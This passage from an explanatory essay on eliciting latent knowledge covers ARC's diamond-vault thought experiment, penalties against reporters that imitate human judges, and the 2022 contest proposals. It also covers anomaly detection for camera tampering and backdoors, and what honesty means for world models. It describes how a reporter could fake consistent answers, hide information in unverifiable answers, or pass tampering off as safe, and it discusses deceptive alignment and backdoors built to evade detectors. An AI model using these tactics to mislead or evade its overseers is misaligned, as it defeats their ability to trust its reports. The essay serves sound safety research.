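The reasoning is that a translator's bits describe how to find human concepts in the predictor, so they also carry a good deal of information about the predictor itself. In the best case, each bit rules out half of the remaining predictors, which lowers the second term by one and cancels what the bit adds to the penalty.

Suppose the translator takes 60,000 bits and the human simulator 40,000. If describing a predictor takes *s* bits, there are 2ˢ possible predictors, and the totals are:

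| | Predictor of 100 million bits | Predictor of 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100,000,000 | 60,000 |
| Human simulator | 100,040,000 | 50,000 |

The translator wins with the large predictor because its size is fully offset. With the small one, only 10,000 bits can be offset. The imitator can also become as specific to the predictor as the translator is, by memorizing the predictor and giving nonsense answers for any other. With the small predictor, this adds 10,000 bits to the imitator's size and removes 10,000 from the other term, so its total stays at 50,000.

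ARC's counterexample is therefore a predictor that is simple to describe but takes an enormous amount of computation to run, such as a few laws of physics applied to every atom in a building. However, such a predictor also needs a long description of what is in the building at the start, including the people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, but they don't consider the question settled.

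Current joint-embedding models seem closer to the case in the left-hand column. LeWorldModel's predictor has about 10 million weights, and a linear probe on its embedding has 192. Christiano and colleagues consider the penalty promising when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor.

Nobody can count predictors directly, so ARC's pseudocode searches for a simpler predictor that is consistent with the reporter. The penalty is higher if the predictor it finds is simpler. To test each candidate, the code draws a latent state *z* from it, turns *z* into footage with observation(*z*), asks a question, and has a person judge whether the reporter's answer fits the footage. A joint-embedding model has no observation function, so this code can't run on it.

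A separate decoder could supply pictures, but the imitator would still lose the advantage the penalty is meant to punish. Rotating every embedding leaves LeWorldModel's expected loss unchanged, but an imitator that has learned to read the original embeddings would misread the rotated ones, just as a translator would. Without SIGReg, even more models are equivalent, since Zhang and colleagues show in *Social-JEPA* that any invertible linear change of the embeddings can preserve perfect predictions. If the search can change the encoder, the number of compatible predictors no longer distinguishes the two reporters.

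Freezing the encoder restores the difference between the imitator and the translator. V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM already train their predictors on frozen encoders, so all candidate predictors would make forecasts in the same format. An imitator that reads only forecasts would work with all of them, while a translator that reads a predictor's internal activations would work with few. But in the table, the translator wins by 40,000 bits, which is the size of the human model. An imitator that only has to notice a visible diamond needs a probe but no human model, so the margin nearly disappears on the toy vault's question.

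### Comparing answers across cases

A human simulator gives the most convincing answer for each case separately, without keeping its answers consistent across cases. Someone who compares many cases might notice, for example, that the reporter mentions only one of two nearly identical attempts to tamper with the camera, because only that one is visible.

In ARC's more exact example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. Over some set of plans, there is a 1% chance that the vault succeeds and a 1% chance that it tampers with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time. Some of the plans have an innocuous-looking feature, X, such as reading one memory location repeatedly. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera's memory, so it gives tampering a 49% chance when X is present. People can notice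 X but don't know what it does, so they still put tampering at 1%.

With X, the predictor predicts about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe. The human simulator models how a person would explain this forecast. A person would consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations, so each gets about 25%. The person would rarely believe both, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe.

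| When X is present | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

Christiano and colleagues say the imitator reports both 0.5% of the time, though the method in their footnote gives about 0.25%. Either way, the two answers occur together far less often than they would by chance, with a correlation of about −0.3. Among 200 plans with X, the imitator would report both once or not at all, while unrelated events would coincide about 12 times.

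The telltale correlation can also be positive. Suppose X reduced the chance of a safe-looking diamond to 0.5%, below the 2% that people expect. The imitator would then report tampering and a safe diamond together about four times as often as if the two reports were independent. The owner can tell which sign to penalize by checking whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe.

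A reporter can learn to remove the correlation. It starts with the human simulator's answers and searches for features of the current case that would produce a suspicious pattern. It then shifts its answers to offset that pattern, without changing its forecast of what the camera shows. In the example, it could report tampering in 29.3% of cases, a safe diamond in 29.3% and both in 8.6%. The correlation is zero because 0.293 × 0.293 = 0.086, and at least one of the two still happens in 50% of cases, which is necessary to match the footage. But when the diamond looks safe, it reports that the diamond really is safe 59% of the time, while the true figure is about 2%.

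To do this, the reporter must know in which direction people are wrong about X. It could learn this by running the predictor on many cases, but that might take more computation than translating honestly. ARC answers that a model of intermediate size could find many of the human errors with very little computation. If the human model has N nodes and the predictor has 10¹² × N, the intermediate model could have 2N. The cheating reporter could even look more consistent than the translator by introducing a correlation with the opposite sign.

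Consistency checks might still work. Christiano and colleagues describe their argument against them as "very far from watertight". The owner chooses which cases to compare, and the reporter doesn't know the choice when it answers. They compare this to a result in complexity theory, in which a weak examiner can check far more when questioning two witnesses who can't communicate. Giving false answers that are consistent across every possible comparison may take more work than telling the truth.

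This penalty carries over to joint-embedding models more easily than the previous one because its code never calls observation(*z*). It samples latent states, asks the reporter questions and tallies the answers. But the tally needs latent states that represent definite outcomes. If LeWorldModel can't predict which plans with X will make the diamond look safe, its forecast for each of them is a blend of the two pictures. The reporter then gets the same blurred vector every time, so there is no pattern of joint answers to examine. Embeddings of recorded outcomes are definite, but a single frame recorded behind a perfect screen doesn't contain the fact that the translator is supposed to report. The penalty needs a latent state that is definite and also retains what happened earlier.

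### What the 2022 contest added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. The prize-winning proposals survived the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but ARC then described another way each of the main families of proposals could fail.

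Several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's latent state even when the footage stays the same. This would reward the translator, which distinguishes a safe diamond from a hidden theft, but it would also reward a human simulator that uses the latent state as a random seed. If a viewer would give a hidden theft a 1% chance, the simulator can use the last digits of some activation to pick 1% of the cases and report a theft in those. Its answers then vary with the latent state but don't depend on whether the diamond was stolen.

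Other entrants proposed penalizing a reporter if a small change could turn it into a good predictor of human behavior, since that would suggest it contains a model of people. ARC replied that a human simulator could be scrambled so that extracting its model of people would be harder than learning one from scratch. A stricter version of the many-predictors penalty, which would also penalize reporters that are easy to adapt to other predictors, fails for the same reason.

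Many prizewinners required the reporter's answers to be useful to a second AI, most often one that had to guess the predictor's activations from them. In *ELK contest submission* (2022), Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar made the predictor itself depend on the reporter's output. A human simulator would pass on less of the predictor's knowledge, so its forecasts should be worse. But a reporter can hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Restricting the wording and demanding consistent answers makes this harder, but tampering always leaves some questions that can't be answered from the footage, and the reporter can hide information in its answers to those.

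Sam Marks proposed penalizing reporters that change their answers abruptly. In a series of thefts, the screen could go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe" at that point, though almost nothing about the theft has changed. ARC objected that a predictor's latent space may not be continuous. If it stores sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes.

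Joint-embedding models seem better suited to this proposal, since in Klindt and colleagues' ideal case the distances between embeddings equal those between states of the world. But a perfect screen gives the safe diamond and the hidden theft the same embedding, so a reporter that reads the embedding and whose answers never jump must give the same answer for both. The penalty would therefore work against the translator in the case where the owner needs the translator.

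Another popular idea was to limit how many activations the reporter may read. This has an additional problem in a joint-embedding model, because a rotation can spread a fact stored in one coordinate over all 192. *DSReg* aims to remove this freedom, so that each number in the embedding equals one true variable, apart from its order and sign:

*ẑ*ᵢ = ±*z*_π(i)

where π is some reordering of the variables. Counting activations would then mean something. It still wouldn't favor the translator if a person's belief depended on fewer variables than the truth, which is ARC's counterexample when the reporter chooses what to read. If the designer chooses instead, the needed fact may be stored somewhere else in each new case.

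The remaining proposals fail in more varied ways:

| Proposal | How training could still produce a bad reporter |
|---|---|
| Compress the state so that it answers questions but doesn't reveal the footage | The compressor runs the human simulator and stores its conclusions |
| Edit the state to change one answer, rerun the predictor and see whether the other answers change sensibly | The reporter treats one part of the state as a signal. A small edit there makes it act out what a person would say about the changed situation |
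| Train reporters for a series of slowly improving predictors, with only small changes between them | The predictor starts to forecast in a new way, and the reporter adds a human simulator for that part |
| Let the predictor pass work to a model that reasons as people do | The reporter invents a computer in the vault, so that the model spends its time on a calculation the predictor wants |
| Train on a series of better and better judges | The reporter imitates a very good judge who can still be fooled |
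| Hide random parts of the input | The reporter guesses what a person who saw the rest would say |

Compression comes closest to working. To compress perfectly, a bad compressor might have to consider every possible world, and ARC accepts that translation could therefore take less computation. The idea of better and better judges is close to what Harris and colleagues later tried on language models. Their result doesn't rule out ARC's counterexample, because a good human judge could check every answer in their arithmetic test.

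### Penalties that look beyond the answers

Christiano and colleagues argued informally that a training method has to use more than a reporter's answers, since many reporters give the same answers in training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved this as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. Their version of the human simulator is the "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer its evaluator, human or not, would judge true.

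They prove two results about agents that perform optimally however conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, a method that doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another may produce an evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in the training set but miss a subtle bug planted in a later one. Training on those labels can't determine whether the agent learns to judge programs or to predict the engineer's labels.

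The second result does not rule out most of ARC's penalties. A penalty on computation or on reading late activations makes training favor some agents over others that answer identically, so the method is no longer indifferent between them. The consistency penalty is more vulnerable to the result because it scores only answers, though it compares them across many cases. Friedl and colleagues also prove a more general lemma that if two goals require the same behavior throughout training, the agent may pursue the wrong one afterward. The lemma would apply to a reporter that fakes the right correlations if its score matched the translator's.

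The theorem assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. *Natural Latents* (2025) addresses that mismatch. For two models that make the same predictions about what they observe but use different hidden variables, it gives conditions under which one model's variables must be a function of the other's. This can show that a translation exists, but not that training will find it instead of an imitation. The result also assumes that both models give probability distributions over the same observations, and a joint-embedding model doesn't give one for camera images.

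ARC has since changed its approach. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano describes a program that looks for explanations of how a network produces its behavior and uses them to predict what it will do in new situations. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says ARC hopes to monitor training for structure as the model acquires it. Christiano gives about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. A footnote links the new approach to the old penalties by suggesting that such explanations might let developers define a loss by the reasons for a pattern instead of the pattern itself.

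Christiano and colleagues recommended that an owner who had to act without a solution train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails on an unfamiliar plan will probably say what a person who saw nothing wrong would say, so one alarm should outweigh the other reporters' reassurances. But if ten reporters each independently raise a false alarm on 2% of safe plans, the owner will reject 18% of the safe plans. The method also needs at least one reporter that can detect the theft. If the latent state no longer contains information about the diamond, all ten reporters will miss the theft, whatever penalties they were trained with.

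## Can tampering be detected without translating anything?

An owner who only wants to reject tampering can do so by detecting when a plan makes the diamond appear on camera in an unusual way, without translating everything the predictor represents. ARC turned to this idea after its report on eliciting latent knowledge. The approach uses no reporter, so the model doesn't need to process questions.

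### From consistent answers to normal reasons

The idea began as a way to choose between reporters. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11, and both the direct translator and the human simulator give answers that fit this expectation. Christiano and colleagues pointed out in an appendix to their report that the answers fit for different reasons. The predictor might have one neuron for "diamond in the room at 10 minutes" and another for 11 minutes, with a large weight between them. The translator's answers agree because of that weight, while the human simulator's agree because it searches for a consistent story about the footage.

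If developers could write such reasons down, they could train a reporter together with its reason and prefer reasons that are short or that lie inside the predictor. They could also treat a reason as evidence and ask how much more likely it would be if the reporter had matched human concepts to the right parts of the predictor. The human simulator's consistency would then be little evidence of a correct match, because its search would account for that consistency. Christiano and colleagues were probably more excited about this approach than any other, though they couldn't define what counts as a reason.

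*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) proposes a method that doesn't use a reporter. It starts from a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Developers look for an explanation, based on the model's weights and inputs, for why the model so often predicts a visible diamond. When a new plan leads to the same prediction, they check whether that explanation accounts for the new prediction. If it doesn't, the owner rejects the plan.

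In ARC's example, the diamond looks the same from frame to frame because the camera keeps receiving light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but this explanation no longer holds. It fails even if the fake is an atom-for-atom copy, because atoms normally stay in place when small disturbances can't move them far, and a swap is a huge disturbance that somebody engineered to end in the same arrangement.

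In the toy vault, the trusted cases have no screen, so the model predicts a visible diamond because the diamond is there and the lens has a clear view of it. Under the stealing plan, the model makes the same prediction because of the screen. The method should flag this plan even if nobody has labeled a screen or has a word for one.

Anomaly detection also requires less of the model than answering a question about the diamond does. The model may stop representing the diamond once it is behind the screen, but it must still represent the screen, which is enough for an anomaly detector.

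### Which reasons are normal?

A trusted set may contain several reasons for a visible diamond, and perhaps a few cases of tampering that nobody noticed. ARC's proposal allows for both. Suppose that separate reasons produce a visible diamond with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The owner chooses a number ε that is larger than tampering's possible share of the trusted cases. Any set of reasons S that covers at least 1 − ε of the total might then be the complete list of good reasons. A new plan *x* gets the score

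score(*x*) = minimum over all such S of the share of the prediction for *x* that S explains

and the owner rejects plans with low scores. Here are two possible trusted sets for the vault, with ε at 1%:

| Why the diamond is visible | Often-robbed vault | Quiet vault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% | 99.1% |
| The vault stops a thief | 29.5% | 0.4% |
| A screen hides the pedestal | 0.5% | 0.5% |
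| **Score of a plan that stops a thief** | 1 | 0 |
| **Score of a plan that uses a screen** | 0 | 0 |

In the often-robbed vault, every set of reasons that reaches 99% includes the successful defenses, so a plan that stops a thief passes. Some sets reach 99% without the screens, so a plan that uses a screen fails. In the quiet vault, some sets also reach 99% without the defenses, so the method rejects plans that stop a thief as well as plans that use a screen.

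ARC considers this a severe problem, because a planner's new defense could look as suspicious as tampering. It hopes that a system could still find plans beyond human understanding, provided that the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. But if the owner's trusted cases include no robberies, the owner may have to reject every plan that stops one.

ARC's suggested repair adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. In trusted cases the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the same diamond. They still agree for that reason when a new kind of defense keeps the diamond safe, but a robber who fools both sensors makes them agree for a different reason. The test is to look for an explanation that covers the trusted cases and accounts for each sensor's reading in the new case, but accounts for as little of their agreement as possible. If such an explanation can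 leave the agreement unexplained, the owner should suspect tampering. ARC made this a lower priority in 2022 because the details depend on what counts as an explanation.

A related idea at ARC is to delete parts of a plan and forecast the result. Half of an honest defense may lose the diamond, but the camera and the plate will both show that it is gone, whereas half of a tampering plan may fake the camera image and leave the plate reading empty. However, if the thief also attacks the sensors, half of an honest defense may protect only one of them, and the forecast readings will conflict just as they do for tampering.

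Tampering can also share most of its mechanism with normal operation. A screen is a stable arrangement of atoms, and its light reaches the lens just as a diamond's does. Once the screen is up, the picture stays the same from frame to frame for the same reason as in ARC's example. Only the moment of the switch is abnormal, so an explanation that covers a short stretch of video could miss it. Christiano and colleagues had suggested following the chain of causes back to a time before the AI did anything unusual, as one might trace a strawberry to its plant and the plant to a seed.

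The same difficulty affects ARC's hope of catching deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. ARC expects a later betrayal to have a different mechanism from the earlier good behavior. But one could also describe both as the model doing whatever serves its goal, which makes the mechanism the same. Whether the detector raises an alarm therefore depends on how finely the explanation divides the model's reasoning.

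### What counts as an explanation?

ARC looked for arguments weaker than proofs, in which quantities are assumed to be unrelated until someone points out a connection. It didn't want to require proofs because nobody expects to prove, from the weights of a complicated physical simulation, that diamonds stay where they are. In 2022, about a third of ARC's research went into defining these weaker arguments and another third into using them to detect anomalies.

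By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had made more progress on explaining average behavior than on detecting anomalies. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher there, describes estimators that work from a network's weights without assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose you want the average of about a billion numbers (2³⁰), each +1 or −1, and have no reason to expect more of one than the other. You check 1,000 of them and their sum is 100. Sampling puts the average at 0.1. An estimator of ARC's kind puts it at 100/2³⁰, about one ten-millionth, because it still estimates that the unchecked numbers sum to zero. Such an estimator would not count a thousand harmless forecasts from the vault as evidence that the next one is harmless.

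The Matching Sampling Principle is ARC's conjecture that, for any network architecture, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. ARC has found one for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network, when the inputs follow a bell curve. This estimator calculates the statistics of each layer's outputs from the statistics of the previous layer's, and needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. But a trained network's weights are not random. ARC wants its estimators to use the structure that training creates, but doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this.

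ARC is also working on estimating the chance of a disaster too rare to appear in samples, such as one caused by a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers, fewer than the six in even LeWorldModel's small predictor.

*A Mike's-Eye View* lists anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and its author doubts that anyone at ARC can explain how the method would work, though many colleagues remain optimistic. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by someone who had returned to ARC, is more optimistic and reports that most of the questions in that piece had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025.

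### Experiments with known tampering

Other researchers have tested cruder detectors that don't need a formal explanation. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a version of ARC's vault in Python. The vault is a list containing a diamond object. A protector's code and a robber's code act on it, and then three measurements are taken: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness and a text description of the contents. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. The protector's code has already tampered with the other two measurements, so all three look right although the diamond is gone.

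A code model with 350 million parameters learned to predict these measurements. It trained on 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements were always accurate, and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10% of which faked all three measurements. The detectors had to separate real diamonds from fakes without labels showing which untrusted programs had tampered.

One detector was a probe trained to recognize cases where the measurements disagreed. Disagreement suggests that somebody tampered and only partly succeeded, so the probe might also recognize complete tampering. A second probe was trained on the trusted cases after removing the direction in the model's activations that distinguished good measurements from bad ones. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, but none matched a probe trained on the true answers.

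The results were weaker on the other datasets, which Roger and colleagues consider more realistic than the vault. In stories about an AI that might forge bank records to meet a profit target, the disagreement probe did best but was far from perfect. The simple baselines did better than the new techniques at finding incorrect programs that passed all their tests. The disagreement probe needs several sensors and some failed attempts at tampering, so it can't be trained on a toy vault with one camera.

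Alex Mallen and colleagues tried anomaly detection on the language models they had trained to make errors for "Bob" and answer correctly for "Alice". In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), they collected the outputs of probes on every layer into a vector *x* and measured how unusual it was:

√((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

Here μ is the average vector for Alice's easy questions and Σ describes how those vectors vary. The test was to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. This resembles the owner's position, since people may be able to vouch only for easy cases. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many more features and scoring rules. They found that some detectors worked very well on some tasks but none worked across all models and tasks, and concluded that the technique might be useful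 when little is at stake.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many slightly altered copies of a network and record how the loss on each input changes from copy to copy. If two inputs depend on the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector averages the correlation between a new input and each trusted one:

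score(*x*) = average over trusted *z* of Corr(loss on *z*, loss on *x*)

Nobody knows the correct answer for the new input, so the loss on that input measures how much the altered copies' answers differ from the original network's. A low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

They tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a network and activates with a trigger. For image models, the table gives a rating that rises when a defense blocks the attack and falls when the model loses accuracy. A defense that changes nothing gets 0.5. For language models, the table gives the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one.

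| Test | Keenan and colleagues | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Image models, 5% of training data poisoned | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Image models, 0.1% poisoned | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Language model triggered by a software engineer's biography | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Language model trained to hide its trigger from activation detectors | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The language results are impressive, particularly the biography test, where the model had to infer the person's job. But the model in the last row learned to evade other detectors, not this one. ARC had proposed a harder contest in which the defender commits to a detector before the attacker builds the backdoor. The image ratings are also best cases, because the team set each detector's threshold to maximize its rating.

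Backdoors may be easier to catch than tampering. Extra training adds a backdoor to a network that would work without it, and Keenan and colleagues argue that a mechanism added this way tends to depend on weights that normal behavior hardly uses. But a forecast of tampering may draw on the same knowledge of cameras and light as any other forecast. Their method also separated harmless but unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, such as pictures of house numbers shown to a model trained on objects and animals. Most users would welcome that result, but it would leave the vault's owner with the new-defense problem again.

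### Surprise in a joint-embedding model

A joint-embedding model comes with a simple anomaly signal of its own, its prediction error on the frame that the camera records after an action:

surprise = ‖*ẑ* − *z*‖²

Maes and colleagues used this score to test what LeWorldModel had learned about physics. They took recordings from three simulated tasks and altered each one partway through, either by changing an object's color or by moving objects to random places. Surprise rose sharply after the objects moved, and the rise was statistically significant in all three tasks (p < 0.01). The color changes caused a smaller rise that was not significant. PLDM and DINO-WM reacted to both kinds of change in TwoRoom and PushT, but neither model reacted reliably to either in the Cube task.

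Such an alarm could catch a theft the model had not predicted, if the diamond vanished in plain view. It might miss a fake diamond of a slightly different color, because LeWorldModel barely reacted to such changes. It would certainly miss a perfect screen, which leaves the embedding unchanged.

The alarm is least useful when the planner chooses the tampering itself. With the toy vault's averaged forecasts, the surprise after each outcome is:

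| Plan and outcome | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Guarding; the diamond stays | 0.01 |
| Guarding; the diamond disappears in view | 0.81 |
| Stealing; the screen works | 0.0001 |
| Stealing; the screen fails | 0.98 |

The successful theft is the least surprising outcome, a hundred times less surprising than a successful defense. Lowering the alarm's threshold cannot help, because the alarm would go off in every case where the diamond is safe before it went off for the theft. The signal also arrives only after the vault has carried out the plan.

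ARC's method would instead examine how the model arrives at its forecast, before anyone acts. LeWorldModel has the necessary parts. The behavior to explain is that a forecast lands near the goal embedding, and the trusted set is the plans that people understand. But ARC expected the behavior to be extremely specific, with millions of pixels across several cameras all consistent with one diamond. An encoder may discard much of that detail, leaving less to explain. If it drops the pedestal altogether, the model can use the same computation to forecast the same embedding for guarding the diamond and for stealing it, and no detector can then find a difference.

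Keenan and colleagues' method needs only a trusted set and a network with gradients, so a developer could try it on LeWorldModel. But the planning cost, which is the squared distance to the goal, would be a poor choice of loss. The method mainly compares how losses respond to small changes in the weights, and this cost has zero slope when a forecast matches the goal exactly. The signal would therefore be weakest for the plans the planner ranks highest. Measuring how far the forecast moves along a fixed line, such as the one from the empty pedestal's embedding to the diamond's, would avoid this problem.

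ARC's two-sensor test would need separate forecasts for the camera and the plate. If a model merges both into one embedding, the test can't check whether they agree. Training the model to predict the plate's reading as a separate output, as some of PokeWorld's models did with touch, would keep the forecasts distinct.

### Using a predictor for something else

Another response is to stop searching for plans whose forecasts look good. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) agree that an owner who plans directly with ARC's predictor would probably need some of its latent knowledge. They look for other safe uses of such a predictor, and mainly suggest having it predict useful work by people. For example, a developer could give the predictor an observation of a researcher starting a project and have it predict what a camera over the researcher's desk would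 show a year later.

The vault's owner could ask the predictor in the same way for the plan that a good security engineer would write. This avoids a search that compares thousands of plans by their footage, so nothing would favor plans that fool the camera. The owner would still have to trust the predicted engineer, but would not need to ask the predictor where the diamond is.

This approach can specify only what an observer would see. The owner can ask for a future in which the camera shows a diamond, but not for one in which the diamond is in the vault. Hubinger and colleagues call such a request an observation conditional. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added that the document was an ARC technical report, it wrote an introduction to a promised full solution. Neither text shows the best answer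 the model could have produced.

The predicted author might also be a dangerous AI instead of a person. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this especially when the request describes something very unlikely, such as a huge scientific advance appearing today, because the model may infer that something strange produced the advance. They assume that training has produced a model that only predicts, without pursuing goals of its own.

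Even if all this works, the owner gives up much of the appeal of ARC's planner, which was supposed to find defenses that no person could design or understand. A prediction of human work is limited to what people could plausibly achieve, and Hubinger and colleagues aim only for slightly superhuman results.

Current joint-embedding models can't replace the planner in this way, because nobody can decode an engineer's report from LeWorldModel's 192 numbers. A goal image is also only an observation conditional. The owner could still have people write a few plans they understand and use the model to forecast which will work. A search over just five plans from a security firm is unlikely to find a trick that fools the camera, but the vault can be no safer than the best of those plans makes it.

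## What could honesty mean for a model that makes no statements?

People often describe the aim of eliciting latent knowledge as making a model honest. Honesty ordinarily concerns what someone asserts, but a joint-embedding model makes no assertions. It outputs embeddings, and a planner measures how far they are from a goal.

The most widely accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), requires the speaker to make a statement to another person, believe it to be false, and intend that person to believe it. A statement needs conventional signs, such as words, semaphore flags or a nod in answer to a question. An unmarried person who wears a wedding ring may deceive people but doesn't lie to them. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, adds that a liar has to assert something, which presumably means taking responsibility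 for its truth.

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two kinds of meaning. One is natural meaning, as when smoke means fire because fire causes smoke (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*). Grice pointed out that natural meaning can't be false. If a patient's spots meant measles, the patient had measles. The other kind is what a speaker means, which can be false. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor who rang it is wrong.

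An embedding has at most natural meaning. If the toy vault contains a perfect screen, the embedding of the diamond picture means only that the camera faces either the diamond or the screen, which is true whatever the thief does. On the ordinary view, a bare world model is therefore neither honest nor dishonest.

A reporter that prints "safe" is a harder case because it uses a word. *Natural meaning for natural language* argues that instruments that display words make the distinction between natural signs and language less clear. A fuel gauge that lights up the word "empty" uses a conventional sign, but the driver trusts the wiring, not anybody's intention to inform. Grice found traffic lights similarly hard to classify, because a change to red means that traffic must stop, but it would be odd to say that somebody meant this by that particular change.

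Christiano and colleagues list defining "honesty" among the problems they are not working on, and say that the owner's questions concern objective facts about the room, not whether the AI is "lying". They still call the direct translator the honest reporter. "Honest" could mean that the reporter translates the latent state faithfully, that its answers are reliable, or that nothing rewards the system for misleading its readers. One could also drop the word and ask only for transparency.

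### When is an internal state wrong?

Whether a translation of a latent state is faithful depends on what makes that state represent one thing and not another. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscience, computer science and philosophy use the term "representation". In the loosest sense, a state represents anything it carries information about. This definition gives no grounds for calling a state mistaken. People who put on glasses that flip the image reach to the wrong side at first, but their visual states carry as much information about where things are as they did before. The definition also leaves open what the state is about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture. Similarly, an activation that rises when the camera shows a diamond could represent the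 diamond or the camera's picture of it.

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to supply the missing standard by appealing to functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), he held that a state can't indicate something that isn't so, but it can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so. Artifacts get this function from people. Feser's (2010) summary of Dretske gives the example of a faulty doorbell, which misrepresents only relative to the purpose people gave it.

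Dretske used certain ocean bacteria to show that it can be difficult to say whether a system has made an error, because the answer depends on what its function is. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria point toward magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, where they die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but the magnets have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution selected for both, since the bacteria found low-oxygen sediment by following the field.

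Labels from people who watch footage leave the same ambiguity in the vault. Training on them selects for indicating the diamond, the direct translator's function, and also for indicating its picture, the human simulator's function. To resolve this kind of ambiguity, Dretske proposed that a creature represents the distant fact only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. A reporter might meet this condition if it learned to get the same answer from a pressure plate and then from an infrared camera. But philosophers dispute whether this solves the problem, and a human simulator could also learn to reason from new sensors.

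Ruth Millikan looked instead at whoever uses the signal. A frog darts its tongue at small, dark, moving things, but this feeds the frog only if the thing is food. On Millikan's account, the signal from the frog's eyes therefore means that food is present, and it is false when something else sets it off. The owner of the vault likewise benefits from hearing "safe" only if the diamond is there. By this standard, the human simulator's "safe" after a hidden theft is false, even though the simulator does what its training rewarded.

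Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's account with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. They enjoy seeing red and climb a hill every morning to look for it, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Millikan's account implies that the state that red things cause in them is about the absence of predators, which they can't detect. On the same account, a reporter that can detect only pictures of diamonds would be making claims about diamonds. This seems acceptable for an answer that people read and act on, since they need to know what they may conclude from it.

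Millikan's account works less well for the embedding itself. It requires that evolution or learning has fitted a signal's producer and user to each other. Developers add LeWorldModel's planner only after training, so the only user trained together with the encoder is the predictor, which forecasts the next embedding. If the predictor can do this without information about the diamond, the account gives no reason to say that the embedding is about the diamond.

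### Faithful translation

In the sense closest to ARC's usage, a reporter is honest if it gives the answer that the latent state contains. This resembles sincerity in people, which Marsili says is measured against the speaker's mind, not against the world. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition of lying, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true.

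Suppose that in the toy vault the screen goes up and the diamond stays where it is, but the model wrongly represents it as stolen. A direct translator faithfully reports the latent state and answers "gone", which is false. A human simulator answers "safe", which is true even though it doesn't match the latent state.

Sincerity can also come in degrees. Marsili proposes that a statement is insincere if the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true. Under the toy vault's guarding plan, the model gives the diamond a 90% chance of staying, so the answer "safe" passes this test. It would also pass at 51%, which is too low a threshold for guarding a diamond. A reporter could avoid this problem by giving the probability. If the latent state contains nothing about the diamond, the faithful answer is "unknown", but the reporter has no way to give that answer if the developer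 accepts only "safe" and "gone" in training.

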